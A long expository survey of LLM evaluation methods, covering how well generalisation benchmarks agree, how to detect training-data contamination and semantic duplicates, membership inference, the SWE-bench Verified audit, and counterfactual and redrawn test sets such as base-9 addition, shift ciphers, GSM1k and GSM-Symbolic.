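Six models form 15 pairs. The average τ between two different splits was 0.22, so they ranked only about 9 of the 15 model pairs in the same order. Unrelated rankings would agree on 7 or 8. Repeated runs of the same test had an average τ of 0.76, or agreement on about 13 pairs. Sun and colleagues counted a τ of at least 0.7 as high agreement, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached it.

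Splits of the two human-written datasets agreed much better with each other (0.54) than splits of the artificial ones did (0.22). Splits of the same kind didn't necessarily agree across datasets. All four datasets have a version with longer items in the test set, but the average τ between these versions was only 0.16.

In five of the ten pairs with high agreement, one test is an ordinary random split and the other has new combinations or longer items. For example, the models' ranking on a random split of GeoQuery closely matched their ranking on new query templates in Spider (0.84). The rankings probably agree because some models were better at translating questions into queries, rather than because they had a special ability to recombine parts, which a random split barely requires.

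Some of the disagreement is probably noise. On SCAN's "jump" split, T5 scored 95% and the other five models between 0% and 0.4%, so the order of those five is mostly luck. Sun and colleagues checked for this effect and found no relation between the average scores on two splits and how closely the splits agreed. But an average can obscure the fact that most models scored near zero, since T5 alone raises the "jump" average to 16%. With only six models, one or two unusual scores can also change τ considerably. Even so, the results are strong evidence against treating these benchmarks as interchangeable.

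### Agreement after controlling for in-domain performance

Two shifted tests can give similar results just because models that are good at the original task do well on both. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, the amount of training data, the number of training steps and the number of adjustable parameters. For most pairs of datasets in BOSS, accuracy on the shifted test rose linearly with accuracy on the original one, though more slowly.

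One exception was models trained on MNLI and tested on ANLI. Their accuracy on ANLI first fell as their accuracy on MNLI improved, and rose only later. People wrote the ANLI items to fool earlier models, so a model that learns the usual shortcuts could do worse on them than one that guesses.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT models (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 models (7 to 32 billion) on at most 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI. They tested each model on seven other datasets of sentence pairs at many points during training. They controlled for in-domain performance, meaning accuracy on new items from the training dataset.

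For each test set $d$, they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts accuracy on $d$ from in-domain accuracy. The residual at training step $t$ is the difference between the actual and the predicted accuracy:

$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t^{\text{ind}})$$

The partial correlation between two test sets is the correlation between their residuals. Suppose a model has reached 90% on SNLI, and the curves predict 60% on one test set and 70% on another. If it scores 64% and 67%, the residuals are +4 and −3 points. A positive partial correlation means that a model that does better than expected on one test set tends to do so on the other.

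The correlations between test sets showed no overall pattern. Some pairs had strong positive correlations and others negative ones, and the same pair could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another. The correlations didn't become stronger with larger models. If fine-tuning gradually gave a model a general robustness beyond its in-domain skill, most of the correlations should have been positive.

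Scores on two test sets can be negatively correlated even if the tests don't require conflicting abilities. If a model became more inclined to answer "yes, this follows" at some point in training, its score would rise on test sets where "yes" is usually correct and fall on those where it usually isn't.

Many of the scores were also close to the 50% expected from guessing. The OPT models, for example, scored between 49% and 53% on ANLI, so their residuals on that test are probably mostly noise. The results for the largest OLMo2 model are more informative, because it scored well above chance on most test sets. The experiment covers a single task, and Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the pretraining data included the test sets. The experiment also follows each model through its own training, so it doesn't show whether a model that is more robust than another on one test is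 usually more robust on other tests.

### What a result on a single shifted set supports

The 30-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs with very similar wording. Each score shows only how well the model, after this training, handles sentence pairs like those in that dataset. Testing on MNLI alone could therefore lead a researcher to overestimate how well the model generalises, and testing on PAWS alone to underestimate it.

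A single failure can be enough to refute a general claim. The PAWS score is good evidence that the model had not learned a method for comparing any two sentences, provided that the PAWS labels are correct and use the same definition of "follows". A model that had only memorised which SNLI sentences go with which answers could not have reached 86% on MNLI, so that score rules out this particular shortcut. The model might still rely on another shortcut that works on both datasets.

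More items from the same source don't make the result more general. With 10,000 MNLI items, the standard error of the 86% would be about a third of a percentage point. But the model's scores on the seven shifted test sets averaged 64%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Testing on one dataset, however large, gives no information about that spread. Someone who plans to use a model on contracts would therefore learn more from a few hundred labelled sentence pairs from contracts than from thousands more MNLI items.

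## Checking for overlap with the training data

A model may get a test item right because its training data contained the item or something equivalent. Anyone with the training data can search it for test items, but they first have to decide what counts as a match, because a training text can teach the solution without repeating the question.

### One test item and its paraphrase

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to reword questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. In one question, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and the rest was reworded in the same way.

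The simplest check searches the training data for an exact copy of the question. It misses a copy that writes "sixteen" for "16", so developers usually look for shorter overlaps. An n-gram is a run of *n* words, and a text of *m* words contains *m* − *n* + 1 of them, so Janet's question contains 40 13-grams. OpenAI counted a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3, and 50 shared characters for GPT-4. A copy of the question with one changed word still shares at least 27 of the 40 13-grams, but changing four words in the right places can leave none. The paraphrase shares no run of more than four words with the original ("muffins for her friends") and no string of more than about 25 characters, so both checks miss it.

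Embedding search compares meaning instead of wording. A separate model represents each text as a list of numbers, and the similarity of two texts with lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction. A question about Janet selling eggs at a market should score high against its paraphrase, but it might also score high against a different problem about someone selling apples there. The searcher has to choose a threshold, and the best one can differ between subjects. Yang and colleagues found that 0.8 suited MMLU's abstract algebra questions but missed paraphrases in sociology, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

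"Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples" proposes a two-step check. A similarity search finds the training texts closest to a test question, and a strong language model then judges whether any of them is a rewording. On pairs of MMLU questions, half of them rewordings and half random, this method scored an F1 of 0.94 to 0.97. (F1 combines the share of duplicates found with the share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates, and 1 is perfect.) A 10-gram overlap check scored 0, but that was guaranteed because the rewording program kept trying until the overlap check no longer caught the result. The random pairs also made the test easier than checking real training data, which contains many texts that resemble a test question without being equivalent to it.

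Llama 2 13B's score on GSM8K rose from 28.7% to 95.3% after training on reworded test questions. Its score on MMLU rose from 54.8% to 85.9% after 16 passes through reworded questions and answer options. Incidental exposure during pretraining would be far weaker, so the typical effect would be smaller.

Yang and colleagues also applied their method to real training data. In samples of a few gigabytes from three large code and web collections, they found rewordings of 8.5% to 18.9% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a Python benchmark. They also found that the training set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, contains rewordings of 79 of its own test questions. In one pair, one question asks how many three-digit integers are multiples of 11, and the other asks how many are divisible by 11.

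Other cases are harder to classify. In a GSM8K test question, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. A second GSM8K question has the same structure, but Diane is 16 and the ages are compared when she is 30. The answer to each is the sum of the other two people's present ages, which is 50 in the first and 47 in the second. Memorising one answer therefore does not give the other, but the same method solves both. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is contamination.

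### The search of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues would count Diane's question as a semantic duplicate of Emil's, because learning to solve hers is enough to solve his. They looked for such duplicates in a 1% random sample of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data and in all the data from its main post-training stages. The test items came from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (programming-contest problems), MuSR (murder mysteries with two suspects) and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles).

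For MBPP and CodeForces, the search had four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between each test item and every training text.
2. For each test item, take 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets.
3. Have Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each candidate is a duplicate.
4. Have the stronger Gemini 3 Pro check the pairs that the first judge accepted.

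They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems, but none for MuSR. For ZebraLogic, the reinforcement-learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 18% to 28.4% in the stage before reinforcement learning, when the training data contained no duplicates. It then rose to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and the copies probably helped.

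Only about a quarter of the confirmed CodeForces pairs were restatements or rewordings in the same language, like Janet's paraphrase. In 63% of the pairs, the problems were different but the same algorithm solved both. The problems in such a pair can differ considerably, as in one example from MBPP. The test problem is to find the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the training problem is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second. The string 1001000 becomes −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1, and the best stretch is everything after the first digit, with a sum of 4. A model could learn from the training item how to find that stretch, but not how to recode the string, which is arguably the harder part of the test item.

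### Whether the figures are lower bounds

Spiesberger and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, partly because they searched only 1% of the pretraining data. Even if an item had 100 duplicates in the full data, the sample would contain none of them 37% of the time. They also judged only 100 candidates per item and dataset. They found duplicates for 28.4% of the CodeForces problems when they looked only at the closest match and for 75.9% when they looked at the closest 100, so a deeper search would probably find more.

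The judge also missed some duplicates when Spiesberger and colleagues checked it against their own labels for 190 pairs. It correctly labelled at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task, but when the test item was a special case of the training item, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. For each kind of non-duplicate, it wrongly labelled at most 5.5% of the pairs as duplicates.

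False alarms could inflate the figures, because an item counts as contaminated if the judges accept even one of up to 500 candidates. If an item had 500 candidates and no real duplicates, judges who wrongly accepted 1% of candidates would still flag it more than 99% of the time. This hardly matters for MBPP, where about 40% of the candidates from the most similar 0.1% were judged duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain. It could matter more for CodeForces, where the judges confirmed 1,150 pairs out of as many as 234,000 candidates, or about 0.5%.

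The first judge made no false alarms on 46 CodeForces pairs that were unrelated or shared only a technique. But a judge that wrongly accepted 1% of such pairs would still have a 63% chance of making no false alarms on 46 of them. The second judge presumably removed many false alarms, but 75.9% is a safe lower bound only if it removed nearly all of them. False alarms are much less of a concern for the 28.4% figure, which is based on the closest matches.

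A search that finds no overlap doesn't prove there is none. It may have covered the wrong part of the data, stopped too early or used a judge whose definition of a duplicate was too narrow. A search for single duplicates also can't detect when several training items provide enough information to solve a test item only in combination.

### What standard filters remove

Decontamination, the removal of training text that matches test items, still relies mostly on wording. The developers of Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen models disclosed filters based on shared runs of 10 to 20 words. Of the nine model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, only Gemini 2.5's mentioned a filter based on meaning, without explaining how it worked. They applied several filters to the duplicates they had found:

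| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 shared characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13 shared words (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison somewhat understates how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had removed some matches from the data before the search. Still, it shows that a developer can filter honestly, report that the data is clean and leave most semantic duplicates in place.

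Some developers now check more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, or about 5 million pairs, by matching exact passages, searching for near-duplicates and assessing meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues used only a sample of the pretraining data, but still had around 350 million texts to compare with each test item. A language model could not judge that many pairs at a reasonable cost, so in large collections an embedding search first has to discard nearly all of them.

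### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much duplicates raise a model's score by splitting each benchmark in half and fine-tuning Olmo 3 on exact copies or artificial semantic duplicates of one half. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark. They call it shallow generalisation if accuracy rises on the unseen half but not on the control.

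| Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66% | 28% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 88% | 87% | 28% |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28–30% |
| ZebraLogic: none | – | 37% | 50% |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48% | 43% | 50% |
| ZebraLogic: semantic duplicates | 28–39% | 28–37% | 49–51% |
| MBPP: none | – | 46% | 55% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63% | 49% | 49% |
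| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55% | 54% | 67% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on both halves of MuSR by about 20 percentage points. Training on the non-duplicate texts with the most similar embeddings barely changed accuracy, so a similar topic was not enough to produce the gain. On ZebraLogic, training on semantic duplicates did not help, and training on the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy.

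The unseen MuSR items had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data, yet accuracy on them rose as much as on the seen ones. The model must therefore have benefited from practice with this type of murder mystery, and duplicates of particular items seem to have added nothing. The fine-tuning data also included worked reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 91.6% on MuSR. With reasoning from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy after fine-tuning was about 4 to 5 points lower. Training on newly generated MuSR mysteries that duplicate nothing in the benchmark would be a useful extra control. If accuracy rose as much, the duplicates would matter only as examples of this type of mystery.

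### Gains at natural rates

Spiesberger and colleagues first fine-tuned only on benchmark material, then tried a more realistic mixture. They had found that, for a given MBPP item, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001). They therefore took 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. They trained a comparison model on the original 10,000.

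After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen half was higher with duplicates than without them in all three models:

| Model | Without duplicates | With duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

The result for Olmo 3 is the least convincing. It showed no gain after five passes, while both Qwen models already had a significant one. Part of Olmo 3's later difference arose because accuracy without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

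A rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each test item is natural for elementary Python exercises like those in MBPP, but not for MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the data. The rate is probably close to a worst case, because programming courses often set tasks like MBPP's, such as picking the even numbers from a list. Across MBPP's 257 test items, this rate would mean that about a tenth of all training examples duplicate some item, unless many of them duplicate several at once.

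The evidence that the gains are shallow is weaker than the evidence that they exist. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, a set of mysteries on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, little more than the 24% expected from guessing. A test that is too hard for the model can't reveal a modest improvement in reasoning. The control for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. HumanEval was a reasonable control for MBPP, and the model's score on it rose from 55% to 67% after training on semantic duplicates, so those gains were not shallow. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their controls are weak and recommend choosing ones on which the model scores well above chance.

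### Membership inference

For most commercial models, outsiders have no training data to search and can only examine the model itself. Membership inference tries to determine from a model's output whether a particular text was in its training data. Since training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, an unusually low loss is a clue. But "Happy birthday to you" has a low loss because it is everywhere, and a page of random digits has a high loss even if the model trained on it. One common method corrects for this by subtracting the loss of another model, the reference model:

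$$f(x) = L_{\text{model}}(x) - L_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

If a text has a much lower loss under the model being tested than under a reference model, it may have been in the tested model's training data. Other methods compare the loss with the text's compressed size or with the loss on slightly altered versions of the text, or measure the loss on only the least probable tokens.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. They used models with up to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public dataset, and measured how well each method separated texts in its training set from texts in its test set. For the largest model, the reference method had an AUROC of 57.9% on Wikipedia articles and 55.8% on the Pile as a whole, where 50% is equivalent to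 guessing. No method exceeded 60% on any kind of text except computer code.

There are at least two reasons for this. Developers usually train a model on its pretraining data only about once, which leaves little trace of any single text. Texts outside the training data also overlap heavily with texts inside it. On average, about a third of the seven-word runs in the held-back Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data.

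Earlier studies had reported much better results, and Duan and colleagues suggest that differences in the texts' dates explain at least some of them. Researchers often used older texts as examples of training data and texts written after the model's training as examples of text it had not seen. When Duan and colleagues compared the Pile's Wikipedia articles, collected before March 2020, with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the AUROC of the reference method rose from 57.9% to 79.6%. The newer articles mention people, events and products that did not exist in 2020, which raises the model's loss on them. A program that looked for recent dates could also separate many of these articles without using the model. Someone who set a threshold by comparing old and new texts and applied it to an old benchmark could conclude that the model had trained on the benchmark simply because it was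 old.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that the methods do work if testers pool many documents. If the scores follow normal distributions and a single document gives an AUROC of 55%, averaging the scores of 100 independent documents would give about 90%. A benchmark with 1,000 items could therefore provide enough evidence even if each item provides very little. But pooling also amplifies any difference in date or style between the benchmark and the comparison texts, so the two have to match very closely.

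A stronger method trains many reference models to measure how the loss on a text depends on whether the text was in the training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) applied it to models with up to 1 billion parameters. It succeeded, but the AUROC stayed below 70% in practical settings. Few outsiders could afford to train many copies of a current commercial model, even if they knew how its developers had built it.

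Membership inference is also poor at detecting paraphrases. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with others of similar meaning. A threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of texts from outside the training data flagged only 2% to 8% of these altered texts. If a model had trained on a reworded version of every item in a benchmark, membership inference would probably fail to flag the original items.

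### Testing the order of a benchmark

Most benchmarks are public files with their items in a fixed order. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never trained on the file has no reason to find it more probable than any other. A model that has trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) turns this into a statistical test, which in its simplest form computes the probability of the whole file in its published order and in $m$ random orders. If $k$ of the random orders are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is

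$$p = \frac{k + 1}{m + 1}.$$

If the published order scores higher than all 999 random ones, $p$ is 0.001. The test needs no comparison texts, so it avoids the problem of comparing texts from different periods. It detected contamination in models with as few as 1.4 billion parameters and in benchmarks of 1,000 items, including some that appeared only a few times in the training data. It found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models.

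By contrast, *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of language models across many languages, reports that the test flagged every open model examined except the base version of Google's Gemma, at a significance level of 0.001. One of the flagged benchmarks was XQuAD, which has several questions about each passage. If its file keeps these questions together, the published order is more coherent than a random one, and even a model that had never trained on the file would assign that order a higher probability. The test is valid only if the items could have come in any order, so a positive result for such a file is weak evidence that the model trained on it, unless the tester keeps each passage's questions together when shuffling.

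A negative result still leaves many kinds of contamination possible. The test would miss the items if the developers had shuffled them before training, or if the training data contained them on many separate web pages or as paraphrases in a different order. It can detect only one particular file, but any text that teaches the solutions can raise a benchmark score.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

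SWE-bench gives a model a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to change the code. Hidden tests check whether the change works. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that human engineers checked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported two problems with it: faulty tasks and contamination.

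Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a solver without it could score at most 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

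Tests with unstated requirements can help reveal contamination, because a model that passes one has either guessed the requirement or learned it somewhere. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a remark that Django, the project in question, might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

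OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, using hints and different prompts. Another model judged whether the answers contained details that were not in the hints. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code change for one task. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix when told only the task's identifier. This is strong evidence that all three had trained on some of the solutions. OpenAI did not estimate how many tasks were affected or how much they raised the scores.

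These models could have learned the fixes without training on the benchmark itself, because Django's current code contains them and programmers discuss them in public. The identifiers also include the number of the original code change, so a model could connect an identifier with a discussion on GitHub. Removing the benchmark's own files from the training data would not have prevented this.

A model may have learned from a solution even if questioning fails to elicit it. A different hint might have worked, or the model might be able to use the solution without being able to recite it. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on altered versions of test items will not complete the originals word for word either.

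OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination and no complete fix. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Faulty tasks can therefore make a benchmark a poor measure even when it is relatively free of contamination.

### Practice for the test and harmless overlap

Since a tester usually can't establish what a model has practised, another option is to give all models the same practice before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 pretrained models. They first estimated how much better the newer models were after allowing for the amount of computation in pretraining:

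$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

In this formula, $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the amount of compute, $c_e$ is the point where accuracy starts to rise above chance, and $r$ is chance accuracy. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average advantage of the newer models. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

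They then fine-tuned every model on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on both benchmarks. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think that practice with multiple-choice questions explains the newer models' lead on MMLU better than memorised questions do. Their evidence comes from two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, where a model's answer is usually taken to be the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation. The newer models had no clear advantage in this format, but they did considerably better than the older ones when the same questions listed four options and asked for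 a choice, as MMLU does. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats, whereas practice would help only in the second.

Spiesberger and colleagues do not regard training on duplicates of test items as cheating. A company that wants a model to write short Python functions should train it on short Python functions, and duplicates of MBPP items are then legitimate training data. The resulting score is fair evidence that the model can write such functions, but not that it could solve unfamiliar kinds of programming problem. They accept that developers may prefer to include all common tasks in the training distribution rather than rely on generalisation, but they want developers to say so.

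Even when a model was meant to learn the tested skill in training, overlap can make its score misleading if test items have duplicates in the training data more often than users' requests do. Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks that have a duplicate and 50% of the others. If every benchmark item has a duplicate but only 60% of users' requests do, the model would score 90% on the benchmark and 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% on the requests. A tester with access to the training data could look for such a gap by scoring items with and without duplicates separately. The comparison would need to account for difficulty, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

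## Test sets designed to be new to trained models

Testers who can't search a model's training data can try to build a test whose items are unlikely to be in anyone's. They do this in four main ways, which differ in how much stays familiar to the model:

| Construction | What is new | What stays familiar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed rule | The correct answer to a familiar kind of question | The format and the general method | Add 25 and 37 in base 9 |
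| Redrawn item | The story, the names or the numbers | The kind of problem and how to solve it | A freshly written school arithmetic problem |
| Rare formal system | The notation and its basic operations | The problem to solve | Add two numbers in the programming language Brainfuck |
| Late or hidden item | The item itself | Possibly everything else | A problem from last week's programming contest |

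### Arithmetic in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed one assumption in each of 11 tasks that language models did well on. They call the results counterfactual tasks. One is two-digit addition in base 9, where a column carries when it reaches 9 instead of 10. In 25 + 37, the last digits add up to twelve, which is one nine and three ones, so you write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 63 instead of 62.

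A model that answers 62 may be bad at base 9, or it may have ignored the instruction. To tell these apart, the researchers added a much simpler comprehension check for each task. For base 9, they asked which number comes next after a given one (after 18 comes 20). GPT-4 had these results when told to think step by step:

| Task | Changed assumption | Ordinary version | Changed version | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
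| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Locating objects from compass directions | North and south swap | 98% | 71% | 100% |
| Logical deduction | The premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

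Half the openings were legal, so the chess result is hardly better than guessing. GPT-4 passed nearly all the checks, so misunderstood instructions can explain only a small part of these drops. But the checks are easy, and a model may correctly answer that 20 follows 18 in base 9 and still revert to base 10 partway through a sum.

A test like this also has to leave out items that have the same answer under the old and new rules. About a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 9, such as 23 + 14, need no carrying and so have the same answer in base 10. Wu and colleagues presumably excluded these sums, since an early version of Claude scored only 0.2% in base 9. If they had been included, it could have scored about 24% by ignoring the instruction to use base 9.

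Wu and colleagues chose conditions that are less common than the usual ones but may still appear in the training data, as base 9 does. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 (60% and 74%), which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11 (39% and 57%), which suggests that practice matters. But a changed rule can also make a task harder for anyone. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and a musician asked for the fifth note of a melody in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it.

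GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 addition rose from 39% to 67% when the prompt included two worked examples, and to 88% with sixteen. Wu and colleagues emphasise that accuracy was still about 12 points lower than in base 10. The improvement seems at least as informative, since sixteen sums can't supply the answers to a thousand others. GPT-4 apparently had most of what it needed to add in base 9 but did not use it reliably without examples.

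### Common and rare ciphers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, compared rules that are about equally complex but not equally common. They asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in each of the 25 shift ciphers, using prompts that named the shift and included an example. GPT-4 got 82% of the sentences right for a shift of one, 76% for a shift of three and at least 50% for a shift of 13. It scored below 3% for all other shifts, including 2% for a shift of two.

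The three successful shifts are also the three most common in C4's web pages. Tutorials on ciphers tend to use one or three, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. The number of steps can't explain the results, because GPT-4 did worse on a shift of two than on shifts of one or three. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) also uses shift ciphers because larger shifts take more steps but aren't steadily rarer.

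GPT-4 scored more like a model that has a separate letter table for each common shift than one that counts along the alphabet. Its errors on rare shifts were often fluent guesses. With a shift of 12, for example, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

GPT-4's accuracy depended on how probable the answer was, even when the rule stayed the same. It decoded a shift of 13 correctly 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely sequence of words. A test of whether a model can apply a cipher should therefore include answers that the model could not guess from a few decoded letters. People also use their knowledge of English to decode messages, so a lower score on unlikely sequences does not by itself show that a model's method is bad.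 The size of the drop shows how much of the original score depended on guessable answers.

GPT-4's successors soon did better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It improved most on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. It was still more accurate, and needed fewer reasoning tokens, when the task or the answer was common. The low scores of 2023 are therefore weak evidence about what later models can do, but the advantage on common tasks remained after at least one change in training method.

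### New problems of an old kind

A redrawn test replaces the items in an existing test with new ones that follow the same rule. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) redrew GSM8K by hiring people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. A model that had memorised GSM8K questions should do worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

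Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k works only if the new GSM1k problems are as hard as the old ones. The researchers matched the two sets on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. They also showed people five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People chose correctly 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

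The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. With this many problems, the standard error of a difference is between one and two points for a model that scores around 80%, so a drop of 8 points is far larger than chance would produce. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. Models that gave GSM8K questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops (correlation of about 0.6), as you would expect if the models had memorised some of those questions.

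Memorisation did not explain most of these models' performance. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. The strongest models, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations: these models reason well enough not to need memorised answers, or their developers filter the training data more carefully. They favour the first, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral would be unlikely to filter the data for that model alone.

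Another explanation is that the comparison is least able to detect memorisation in the models that score highest. A model that would get 95% of GSM8K right without having memorised any of it can gain at most 5 points from memorisation.

Models can't benefit on GSM1k from having seen the exact questions, but they can still benefit from training on questions of the same type. Many of its problems probably have semantic duplicates in the training data, so GSM1k tests for memorisation better than it tests whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

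### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Instead of hiring writers, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. A program then filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times, which gave 50 test sets of 100 questions. The reasoning needed for each question stayed the same. Most of the 25 models scored lower on these sets than on the original 100 questions:

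| Model | Original questions | Average of 50 new sets | Standard deviation between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 1.6 |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 1.8 |

Changing only the names had less effect on scores than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from training instead of reasoning formally. Their main evidence was that scores varied between sets and were lower than on the original questions.

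The variation is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemma 2 9B's scores differed by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets. But if it had simply had a 79.1% chance of solving each question, the standard deviation between sets of 100 would have been

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.791 \times 0.209}{100}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points,}$$

which is more than the 3.0 observed. A range of 12 or 13 points is normal for 50 sets with a standard deviation of 3. The variation does show that Gemma could solve some questions with one set of numbers and not with another, since otherwise every set would have given the same score. Occasional arithmetic slips would have this effect too.

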